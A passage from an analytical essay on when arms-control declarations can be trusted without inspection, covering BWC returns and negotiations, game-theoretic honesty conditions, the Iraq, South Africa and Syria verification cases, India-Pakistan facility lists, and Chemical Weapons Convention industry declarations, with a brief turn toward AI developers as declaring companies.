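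The American argument was partly right. Random visits to declared sites would have tested whether declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete. Even at a declared site, inspectors might see only equipment that has a legitimate use. A clean report could then have given a cheater an international organization's apparent approval, which would have been more useful to it than its own declaration.

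The Biopreparat case is a weaker argument against investigations on request. Pasechnik had told the British which institutes to look at and what they were doing. Under the protocol, a government with that information would have had the right to request an investigation. In 1990 the British had to rely on Gorbachev's willingness to let people in. The host would still have had time to clean up, as Biopreparat did, but the 1991 visits suggest that it is difficult to clean up a large institute and keep all its staff to the same story.

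If the danger was false confidence, it ought to be greater still under the system the parties kept, in which nobody checks the returns. The best reply is that hardly anyone has much confidence in the returns, so a cheater has little to exploit. That is probably true, but it suggests that the returns don't build confidence, which is their purpose.

In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed classified American biodefense projects, including one that built a small germ-production plant from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. American officials said the projects were defensive and lawful. Critics replied that the United States had left them out of its annual returns. If the critics were right, even a government that was not building weapons had found reasons to send an incomplete return, and another country that discovered the omission could easily have concluded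 that it was building them.

### The Working Group

Formal discussion of verification then stopped for about two decades. *A Modular-Incremental Approach to Improving Compliance Verification With the Biological Weapons Convention* (Cropper, Rath and colleagues, 2023) describes how it resumed after a review conference in December 2022 set up the current working group. The group deals with seven topics, including confidence-building and verification, and makes all its decisions by consensus.

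The need for consensus has slowed progress. In December 2025, delegations at the treaty's annual meeting, scheduled for three days, could not agree on a program of work and adopted the final report on the first day, according to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations broadly support the working group's draft, while Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" measures in the text on verification.

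Some of the proposals would make the returns more useful without inspections. A draft from August 2025 would have let the UN unit compile factual information from the returns, which it now only counts. Switzerland wanted this so that states could follow trends. Iran insisted that the unit should not use open sources such as news reports and scientific papers. With only the returns to read, the unit could summarize them or notice that a state's return contradicts the previous year's, but it could not notice that a laboratory with its own website is missing from a state's return.

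Switzerland also suggested turning some of the forms into binding declarations if the parties ever agree on verification, and Panama thought the completed forms could help show where inspectors should go. This would give the forms roughly the role that the inventories had under START.

Russia has pressed for a new form on states' military biological work in other countries, and for an addition on animal vaccine plants. Several people whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought these proposals were politically motivated. One said that the information would be interesting in principle, but that the proposal was impossible to take seriously because of its motive and the risk that someone would twist the information for propaganda. That concern was reasonable, given Russia's accusations about laboratories in Ukraine. But the forms leave a gap by not covering these foreign laboratories, and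 the states that run them might have found it easier to answer the accusations if they had already been declaring the work.

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft, including the whole section on confidence-building measures, CBW Events reports. They had also settled almost all of the list of topics for future talks on verification. But agreement on each paragraph is provisional until the group adopts the entire report, and the remaining disputes are among the hardest, including how far the bodies created by the report would have to decide by consensus.

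The group's last scheduled session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that the whole process could collapse if the session fails. Even a successful session would not bring inspectors, because the draft leaves discussion of verification to another working group, which would have to settle whether any arrangements should be legally binding.

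## When a declaration can be believed without inspection

All four regimes relied to some extent on a rival's word or cooperation, with very different results. American officers had good reason to trust a Russian launch notice, while the Soviet Union's biological declarations were misleading for years. Game theorists and political scientists have identified conditions under which a self-interested party will tell the truth, and these conditions explain much, but not all, of the difference between the regimes.

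### Cheap talk and costly signals

In *cheap talk*, the sender loses nothing by sending a message and is not bound by it, and the receiver cannot check it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a receiver can still learn from cheap talk when the two sides want similar things, but learns less as their interests diverge. Washington's message to Moscow after September 11 was cheap talk about American intentions, which satellites could not observe. Moscow could believe it because neither side wanted a war. But if honest and dishonest senders both benefit from being believed, they will send the same message, and the receiver will learn nothing.

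A *costly signal* is an action that leaves an honest sender better off but a dishonest one worse off. Suppose a state gains 10, in any unit, if its rivals believe that it has no secret weapons program. An honest state might lose 3, in inconvenience and revealed secrets, by opening a suspect laboratory to visitors. A cheating state might lose 30, because the visitors would find the weapons, so only the honest state will open the laboratory. Either state might lose only 1 by filling in a form, so both will do it.

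The yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention take officials a lot of work, but they take a cheating state about as much work as an honest one, so the effort is not evidence of honesty. A longer form would help only if cheating states found the extra questions harder to answer than honest states did.

### A simple condition for honesty

Any declaration becomes riskier to falsify if the receiver might discover the lie and respond. Suppose that a party gains G from a lie that succeeds and loses L from one that the receiver detects, and let p be the chance of detection. If telling the truth brings neither gain nor loss, the expected value of lying is

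(1 − p)G − pL

Lying pays when this is above zero, which means when p is below G/(G + L).

| Gain from a successful lie (G) | Loss from a detected one (L) | Lying pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% |

A false launch notice in peacetime belongs near the top of the table because it gains the sender very little and could provoke a nuclear response. A secret biological weapons program belongs nearer the bottom because its owner may expect a large advantage and only diplomatic trouble if it is discovered.

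The condition also shows why the response to small violations matters. Under New START, ten random warhead counts a year would have had about a 66% chance of exposing false numbers on 30 of 300 missiles, but only a 10% chance if there were three such missiles. Suppose Russia would gain 10 from the larger scheme and 1 from the smaller one. If the United States set the penalty at four times the gain, either scheme would be worthwhile only if the chance of detection were below 20%, so the smaller scheme would be worthwhile but the larger one would not. If the penalty were 40 for any proven lie, the threshold for the smaller scheme would fall to 1/41, or about 2.4%, and even a 10% risk would be too much. But such a severe response might wreck a useful treaty over six warheads.

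This calculation leaves out several things, perhaps most importantly that the receiver decides how large L is, and only after it has found the lie. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. If so, L could be small even when detection is certain. Open Skies offers some support for this, since Russia openly restricted flights over Kaliningrad for years.

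False alarms also weaken the incentive to be honest, because a party that may be punished even when it tells the truth has less to gain from doing so. If the receiver wrongly accuses an honest party with probability f, honesty carries an expected loss of fL, and lying is the better choice whenever p is below (G + fL)/(G + L). With G at 10, L at 40 and a 10% chance of a false accusation, the threshold rises from 20% to 28%.

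Timing also matters, because a receiver that discovers a weapon only after it is finished may be unable to take away the advantage it gives its owner. Deterrence depends on whether a potential liar expects to be caught, so a state that hides how good its satellites are may catch more lies but deter fewer of them.

Finally, the formula does not account for the harm that telling the truth can do to the party making the declaration. A truthful declaration can reveal a weakness, and so can the inspection that confirms it.

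### Why rivals refuse inspections

Since inspections make lies less profitable, one might expect states that want an agreement to accept plenty of them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they often don't, using a model in which one state might arm and another watches it. The argument has five steps:

1. Arming is expensive, and so is responding to it. Both states would be better off if they agreed to avoid these costs.
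2. A state will cheat on the agreement if it has a good enough chance of getting away with it. The watching state therefore needs some minimum chance of detecting a secret effort.
3. Monitoring can reveal more than whether a state is cheating. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.
4. The watching state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns. The other state will therefore accept monitoring only up to some maximum.
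5. If the watching state's own sensors provide the minimum, the two can agree without inspections. Otherwise they need inspections, and an agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

Suppose the United States wants a 60% chance of detecting a secret Russian program and its satellites provide 40%. If Russia can safely accept inspections that raise the chance to 70%, a deal is possible. If Russia can safely accept only enough inspection to raise it to 50%, no deal is possible, even though both countries would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

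Coe and Vaynman's condition for an agreement without inspections closely resembles the simple condition for honesty. Let w be the chance that a secret program succeeds within one period, and d the chance that the watching state detects a program that has not yet succeeded. V is the value that the cheater loses if the agreement collapses, A is the advantage from the new weapon and k is the cost of the attempt. Leaving aside a small discount on future payoffs, the agreement can hold if

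[w + d(1 − w)] × V ≥ wA − k

The left side is the chance that the cheating comes to light, through detection or because the finished weapon becomes known, multiplied by what the cheater then loses. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain. With V at 10, A at 50, k at 1 and a 10% chance of success, the watching state needs at least a 33% chance of detection. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 87.5%. A country that can build a weapon quickly therefore has to accept much closer monitoring, or its rivals need much better sensors.

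Negotiations between the world wars fit this account well. The great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear if one was being built. They could not agree on limits for aircraft and armies. Coe and Vaynman argue that only inspections would have been good enough, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Its naval minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

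Iraq between the Gulf War and 2003 is a sadder example. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. He therefore had reason to obstruct inspectors even if he had no weapons to hide, but American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he did. In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages denying that it had any banned weapons. The central claim was true, but Iraq had lied so often that American officials did not believe it, and the United States invaded three months later.

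The usual objection is that domestic politics is a bigger obstacle than military secrets. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because states refuse the inspections that would satisfy the hawks. Their own account of the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles weakens this reply. The Americans reduced the risk to secrets by replacing a demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere" with close monitoring of a single production plant, where a sensor could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. But Soviet leaders also came to worry less about exposing the same secrets, because they concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

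Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role in a later book, arguing that changes of leadership and social unrest can make arms control possible. The trade-off is probably real, but we can't infer from it how much monitoring a particular government will think it can safely accept. A cheating government will also say that inspections threaten its legitimate secrets, so outsiders can't easily measure the trade-off from what governments say about it.

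### When permitted and banned work look alike

How much monitoring an agreement needs also depends on what it limits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies military technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. If they use it widely, an inspector checking one weapon will probably see many other things too. The study covers 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

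| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements possible with or without inspections | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on states' own intelligence or tightly limited inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear fuel, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Modern biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

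Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of this table a "dead zone". Inspectors need to get close to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, but the closer they get, the more commercial and military secrets they see.

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites at the time, and the Soviets rejected the inspections the Americans wanted. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and stayed above ground. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

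Limits on space weapons, by contrast, became harder to verify without inspections. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without inspections because American intelligence was confident that it could recognize a Soviet satellite carrying one. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. These comparisons are useful because they involve the same two rivals, but reconnaissance satellites were also improving and relations between the two countries were changing.

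A competing explanation is that states refuse to limit weapons they value highly. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable. That could explain the lack of limits on drones and cyber weapons without reference to monitoring. It explains less well why both superpowers agreed to limit long-range missiles, which they valued highly. Vaynman and Volpe ask what difference technology makes when everything else is equal, which avoids a direct comparison with this explanation.

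Their treatment of the BWC is less satisfying. It falls in the part of their table where they expect no agreements, yet they count it as support because it has no working verification. The convention does lack working verification, but counting it as support makes the theory harder to disprove. Judging declarations requires only the weaker claim that when banned and permitted work look alike and take place in the same buildings, outsiders are less likely to catch a lie, and improving their chances means exposing more secrets.

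### How much doubt is acceptable

Nobody can reduce the chance of missing a violation to zero, so someone has to decide when verification is good enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay that applies arms-control theory to AI, draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that this judgment is political. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not ban underground tests.

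Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This could work, but its usefulness depended on the local rock, the construction work and whether the explosion stayed contained. Opponents made the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how difficult the method would be and what would happen to a cheater who failed.

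Under the simple condition for honesty, such disputes can continue even when both sides agree on the technical facts. Suppose two officials agree that a treaty gives a 30% chance of detecting a lie. One thinks a cheater would lose four times as much if caught as it could gain, so the chance of detection only has to exceed 20% and the treaty is good enough. The other thinks the loss would only equal the gain, so the chance has to exceed 50% and the treaty is inadequate. A better seismograph could settle their disagreement only if it raised the chance of detection above 50%.

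Taken too far, however, Gallagher's point would make all standards equally good. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Analysts can apply this standard, for example by estimating how many hidden missiles would matter and how quickly the other side could build them. Daley also accepts that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable answers. The U.S. finding on Russian warheads for 2024 roughly met Nitze's standard, since it ruled out a large excess but not a small one. A BWC return by itself would fail almost any version of that standard.

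### Correctness and completeness in three cases

So far, p has been a single chance of detection, but inspectors are more likely to catch a false entry than an omission. The cases of Iraq, South Africa and Syria, which all had inspectors, suggest how much inspectors can do about omissions.

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, regularly inspected the material Iraq had declared and found it where it should have been. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much broader powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear center the IAEA had been visiting, but its routine inspections there had covered only declared material.

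American intelligence had also missed the size of the program. Iraq kept hiding parts of it for years after the war, along with most of its biological weapons program. Coe and Vaynman note that these were discovered only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. In response to the Iraqi case, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that asks states to declare more of their nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places.

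South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and that autumn it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material. The IAEA had recently failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, and its members asked it to check that South Africa's inventory was complete. This was difficult because South Africa had been enriching uranium without full international inspection since the 1970s.

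South Africa gave the inspectors a big advantage by letting them see the operating records of its enrichment plants. Enrichment separates uranium into a product rich in the isotope uranium-235, which bombs need, and a waste stream with less of it. The amount of uranium-235 that enters a plant should therefore equal the amount that comes out. Suppose the records show that 700 kilograms of uranium-235 went in and 400 left in the waste. The product should then contain the other 300 kilograms. If the state declares only 250, 50 kilograms are unaccounted for. The agency's early calculations for the South African pilot plant did not balance. After a long study of the records, it concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced.

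In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The 1991 inventory had included the material from the weapons but had not said what it had been used for, because the treaty did not require South Africa to disclose that. The IAEA then examined the former weapons program too and found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back. It could not prove that nothing was missing, but records covering the plant's whole history would have been hard to falsify consistently, and South Africa wanted other countries to accept that it had disarmed.

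After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, Syria declared its chemical weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors confirmed the destruction of every production facility it declared, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. But the OPCW kept finding gaps and contradictions in the declaration. By May 2026, only seven of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014 were resolved, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

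After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors visit suspected sites and interview people who had worked on the weapons. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions at several of them. According to the United Nations, the finds included rockets of the same type that struck Ghouta, near Damascus, in the chemical attack of August 2013. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the OPCW's director-general said the finds confirmed what its staff had maintained since 2014, that the old government had withheld information.

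In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). By October Syria's new government had handed over about 100,000 documents on the chemical weapons program, Jeles (2026) reports for the state news agency in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*.

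Even a government that wants to make a complete declaration may be unable to. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect his country's declaration to be 100% accurate, and he partly blames Israeli airstrikes and the regional conflict, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. In one case, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported them to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. The effects of a false or incomplete declaration can therefore outlast the government that made it, because its successors inherit the weapons without a reliable list.

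Inspectors in Iraq and Syria were good at confirming what the governments had declared, but they learned the most about omissions after the government lost a war, an insider defected or new rulers opened the archives. The Syrian inspectors did not find the hidden weapons while Assad was in power, but they noticed that his account was inconsistent and refused for more than a decade to call it complete. In South Africa, inspectors became reasonably confident that the declaration was complete, but the government had already given up its weapons and opened its records, which a country still hiding a weapon would have had no reason to do.

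### Comparing the regimes

Four factors might explain why some declarations were more reliable than others: whether outsiders can see what is declared, how much a party gains by lying, whether the duty to declare is legally binding, and what the recipients do with the information. The table includes an exchange between India and Pakistan, which is a useful test because it has never had inspectors.

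| | Visible to outsiders? | Gain from lying | Binding? | Use of the information | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1988 launch notices** | Yes | Small, except before an attack | Yes | Officers compare notices with radar tracks | No known breakdown |
| **New START inventories after inspections stopped** | Missiles and bombers, but not warheads | Moderate | Yes | Analysts track individual missiles | Good evidence on large numbers, doubts about small ones |
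| **Open Skies images** | Yes, through the flights | Small, since both sides handle the images | Yes | Parties study and share them | No known fakes, but open refusals of access |
| **BWC returns** | Barely | Large for a state with a weapons program | Only politically | Few officials read them | False Soviet returns for years |
| **India-Pakistan facility lists** | Reactors mostly, other plants less | Small for known sites, larger for secret ones | Yes | Each side knows which sites it must not attack | Exchanged every year, but of doubtful completeness |

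Legal force seems to explain the least about whether a declaration can be believed. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has had little effect on whether arms control succeeds, and that states mostly comply because they fear others will respond in kind. The Soviet biological weapons program fits this finding, since it violated a binding ban as well as undermining the voluntary reports. A binding duty may do more to keep states sending notices than to make those notices accurate. Russia and the United States seem to have kept sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, while Russia suspended its notices under the voluntary Hague Code. But the Code also has vaguer rules and many more members, so the legal difference may not be the reason.

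How receivers use a declaration probably matters more, because nobody will catch a false one without comparing it with other evidence. Suppose evidence against a false declaration exists half the time, but someone checks the declaration against that evidence only one time in ten. The chance of detection is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If someone always checked, it would be 50%. Having more people read BWC declarations might therefore be a cheap way to make lying riskier, although it would not help with a laboratory that had left no evidence outside its walls.

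Two factors remain the strongest candidates for explaining when a declaration can be believed without inspection: how much the declarer gains from lying and whether outsiders can see what is declared. One simple hypothesis is that unchecked declarations are believable only when outsiders can see what is declared. The launch notices and the BWC returns fit this hypothesis well, but New START is a better test because it allows a comparison within one treaty. After inspections stopped, the United States could still track missiles and bombers fairly well, but it became unsure about the warheads it could not see.

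Vaynman and Volpe provide some indirect support. They found eight cases in which states agreed on limits without any cooperative monitoring, for weapons as different as machine guns, lasers and submarines. In all eight, outsiders could distinguish the military version from civilian equipment fairly easily. But they studied what kinds of agreement states could reach, not how honestly states declared their weapons. States may also have left out inspections because they didn't care very much whether others cheated.

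The message after September 11 counts against the hypothesis, because Moscow could believe it without being able to observe why American forces had gone on alert. But a single reassurance during an emergency is very different from an inventory of weapons, so a standing exchange of lists is a harder test.

### The India-Pakistan facility lists

India and Pakistan agreed in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every January 1 since 1992, they have exchanged lists of the facilities that the agreement covers, with the latitude and longitude of each. The facilities include reactors, plants that enrich uranium or process fuel, and stores of radioactive material. The lists are confidential, and neither country may inspect the other's sites to check them. The two countries exchanged lists for the 35th consecutive year on January 1, 2026, less than eight months after fighting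 a brief conflict with missiles and drones.

At first, this looks like strong evidence against the hypothesis. Two hostile states have exchanged secret lists of sensitive sites for more than three decades without inspections, and some of those sites are hard to identify from outside. A reactor is easy to recognize in satellite images, but a centrifuge enrichment plant can look like an ordinary factory.

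Putting a reactor on the list gains it a promise of protection and reveals almost nothing, because the other side already knows where the reactor is. G in the honesty condition is therefore negative for such a site, so a country would have no reason to lie about it even if the chance of detection were zero. The owner of a secret enrichment plant, however, may trust secrecy more than a rival's promise. The lists are therefore likely to be accurate about well-known sites and unreliable about secret ones. The limited evidence fits this expectation. After the first exchange in 1992, each country reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant.

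The lists help prevent an attack by mistake, and they make it hard for either government to claim later that it didn't know a building was a reactor. Neither country has openly attacked a site on the other's list, though both had other good reasons not to, including the risk of spreading radiation and starting a nuclear war. The lists are much less useful as an inventory of nuclear programs, because each state has the most reason to omit the sites that the other knows least about.

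The hypothesis therefore needs a second condition. Unchecked declarations can work where outsiders can see the thing declared, or where the declaring party benefits from telling the truth. The lists and the September 11 message both depended on that benefit. Even this version has little support, because visibility and a motive for honesty usually occur together. Missile tests are visible and states rarely want to lie about them, while the opposite is true of secret biological work, so these two regimes alone cannot show which factor made the difference.

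Cases that separate visibility from the motive to be honest are more informative. The interwar naval powers had a reason to cheat on battleships but could expect others to notice, and those limits mostly held until the mid-1930s. The India-Pakistan lists are harder to check, but both countries gain something from honesty, and the lists seem to be reliable only for sites that each country loses little by declaring. These cases suggest that visibility and motive each help on their own. But there are only a handful of regimes, several involve the same two rivals, and governments keep most of the declarations secret.

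The evidence is also biased, because successful lies do not appear in the record. Historians know about the false Soviet, Iraqi and Syrian declarations because of defections, a lost war and a revolution. If Assad were still in power, the bombs that inspectors found in 2026 might still be hidden, and nobody outside his government could say how much Syria had left out of its declaration.

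## How arms control has handled declarations by private companies

The declarations described so far came from governments, mostly about their own forces and laboratories. AI developers are companies, which can't sign treaties. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) note that many successful Cold War confidence-building measures were "exclusively governmental orchestrations". Shoker, who led a team at OpenAI, and her colleagues conclude that AI companies should join the talks. A skeptic could conclude instead that the precedents don't apply to companies.

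Arms control has applied to private companies before. Private companies built American missiles, and from 1988 Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a company's rocket plant in Utah under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A much larger example is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997. Many chemicals that could go into a weapon also go into plastics, inks or medicines, so checking compliance with the ban required looking at commercial industry.

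The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) binds only governments, so each government has to pass laws that make companies report on certain chemicals and admit inspectors. It then declares the companies' activities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to the OPCW (2025), there were 5,502 declarable sites in 80 countries at the end of 2024, and inspectors could visit 5,072 of them.

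### Which plants have to report

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. It also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because their owners might be able to switch the equipment to making weapons. The table combines the OPCW's figures with inspection thresholds from the UK National Authority's guide for companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

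| Type of site | What opens it to routine inspection | Declarable sites | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** (nerve agents and others with almost no peaceful use) | Any declared production | 28 | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| **Schedule 2** (limited commercial use) | More than 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 457 | 229 | 42 (18%) |
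| **Schedule 3** (large commercial use) | More than 200 tonnes a year | 400 | 374 | 10 (3%) |
| **Other organic chemicals** | More than 200 tonnes a year | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |

At the 2024 rate, an average Schedule 2 plant could expect an inspection about every five and a half years, and a plant in the last row about every 32 years. The OPCW considers risk and earlier visits when it chooses plants, so the selection isn't entirely random. But most plants will rarely be inspected.

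### One plant's declaration

A hypothetical British company made 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2025. The chemical is a solvent for inks and can also be used to make mustard gas. It belongs to the group of Schedule 2 chemicals with a 10-tonne inspection threshold.

A company sends its figures to the UK National Authority, a small office in the energy ministry that collects information from about 350 organizations a year. Britain asks about even small quantities of Schedule 2 chemicals, whereas the treaty requires a declaration about an individual plant once it passes one tonne. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes how the office then passes the declarations to The Hague through a secure online system. The office has 90 days from the end of the year to do this.

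The company also had to forecast its 2025 production in the autumn of 2024. If it later decided to do more than it had forecast, it had to give notice before starting. The *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* of India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention set the deadline for this notice at five days before the activity begins. The chemical system is much like START, with a periodic inventory and notifications in between.

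According to the Indian guidelines, a plant above the inspection threshold gets its first inspection within a year of its first declaration. Schedule 2 sites in Britain have since been inspected every three or four years, according to the British guide. The company gets at least 48 hours' notice. Usually two to four inspectors come, escorted by British officials, and may stay up to 96 hours. The inspectors arrive knowing very little about how the plant works, because the declaration covers what the company makes and how much, but not its manufacturing process.

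Inspectors can ask to see production halls, disused equipment, waste treatment and the first-aid room. The guide doesn't explain why the first-aid room is included, but one reason may be to check for nerve-agent antidotes, which an ink factory would have little reason to stock in quantity.

Then they check the company's records. Suppose the company started the year with 3 tonnes in stock and made 40, so it has 43 tonnes to account for. Its records show that it sold 30 tonnes, used 8 in its own inks, lost 1 as waste and has 4 left, which adds up to 43. If the invoices and delivery notes showed sales of only 25 tonnes, 5 tonnes would be missing. To hide this, the company would have to forge sales records that agreed with its stock records and tax accounts, and perhaps with a customer's records.

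To protect its secrets during an inspection, the company may cover unrelated equipment, log off computers and limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. It can also offer "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet instead of seeing all of them. The guide warns companies to use these methods sparingly, because routine use looks suspicious. A company that restricts access must still show that it is complying.

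Before the inspectors leave, British officials check that they have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent. The company has a say in how the OPCW classifies the inspection report. The OPCW classifies confidential information as restricted, protected or highly protected. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked for its name to be highly protected, and the OPCW's annual report still calls it only "a State Party". In Britain, unauthorized disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act is a crime.

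**Mistakes and penalties.** Inspectors grade the problems they find by severity. For a wrong address or a slightly wrong production range, they ask the company to correct its next declaration. An undeclared plant or a badly wrong quantity is an "issue requiring further attention", and the company must correct and resubmit its declaration. The most serious grade, "uncertainty", means the inspectors could not reconcile the company's records or did not see enough to rule out banned production. The company may then face prosecution for failing to keep records or for refusing access.

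An uncertainty also embarrasses the government, because it suggests to other members that the country is breaking the treaty. The British government therefore has its own reason to make sure that companies, such as ink manufacturers, keep their invoices.

### What the inspections find

The 200 industry inspections in 2024 produced no uncertainties and 11 issues requiring further attention. In 108 of them, inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information. Because of errors in declarations, inspectors also visited three plants that were not open to inspection. Most of these companies presumably had nothing to hide. If honest companies make this many mistakes when they know that inspectors may come, the unchecked biological returns probably contain many unnoticed errors.

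The lack of uncertainties is less informative, since anyone making weapons would probably avoid a plant that inspectors might visit. To check whether declarations are complete, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. The host cannot refuse unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes against the request. But no state had requested one between 1997 and October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), even though the OPCW had spent years unable to confirm Syria's declaration. The possibility of a challenge inspection therefore probably doesn't deter many violators.

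Another check compares different countries' declarations. When a company exports a listed chemical, both the exporting and the importing country declare the transfer, so a false entry by one of them should show up as a mismatch. But in the 2023 data, 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, or about 70%, showed mismatches. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January could cause one. A real diversion would be very hard to pick out among so many innocent mismatches. START avoided this problem by giving every missile its own number, which isn't practical for a liquid.

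Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. It carried out about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, and 200 in 2024. India (2025) pressed for a return to 241, and the OPCW (2025) budget provides for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. The budget for verification of all kinds is about €33 million in 2026. This is cheap for a system that covers 80 countries' chemical industries, but the system relies heavily on national authorities, whose legal backing varies. The OPCW (2026) reported in March that 131 of the 193 members had passed laws covering all the basic measures the treaty requires, 36 had covered only some, and 26 had no such law or had sent no information about one.

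### Why the chemical industry helped

Chemical companies advised the negotiators of this system through their trade associations during the 1980s, and at a 1989 conference in Canberra, industry representatives from many countries publicly supported a ban. Around the same time, more than a dozen governments on both sides of the Cold War held trial inspections at working plants, including one in West Virginia. Companies learned from these trials what an inspector would see, and negotiators learned which records they would need. The final treaty included a separate annex on protecting confidential information.

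One common explanation is that the industry wanted to repair its reputation. A leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and Western companies had sold Iraq chemicals and equipment that it used to make poison gas. Another explanation is that companies expected some kind of controls anyway and preferred to help write them. They already dealt with safety and environmental inspectors, so a few more inspections may not have seemed very threatening.

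The third explanation is trade, since the treaty forbids members to trade Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. When the U.S. Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry's association lobbied for the treaty and warned that staying out could cost as much as $600 million a year in exports.

Trade explains the lobbying in 1997 very well but the industry's help in the 1980s less well. Companies already worried about differing national export controls, but the trade restrictions were still under negotiation. Reputation and the wish to shape the rules probably mattered more then.

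### Why American drug companies did not

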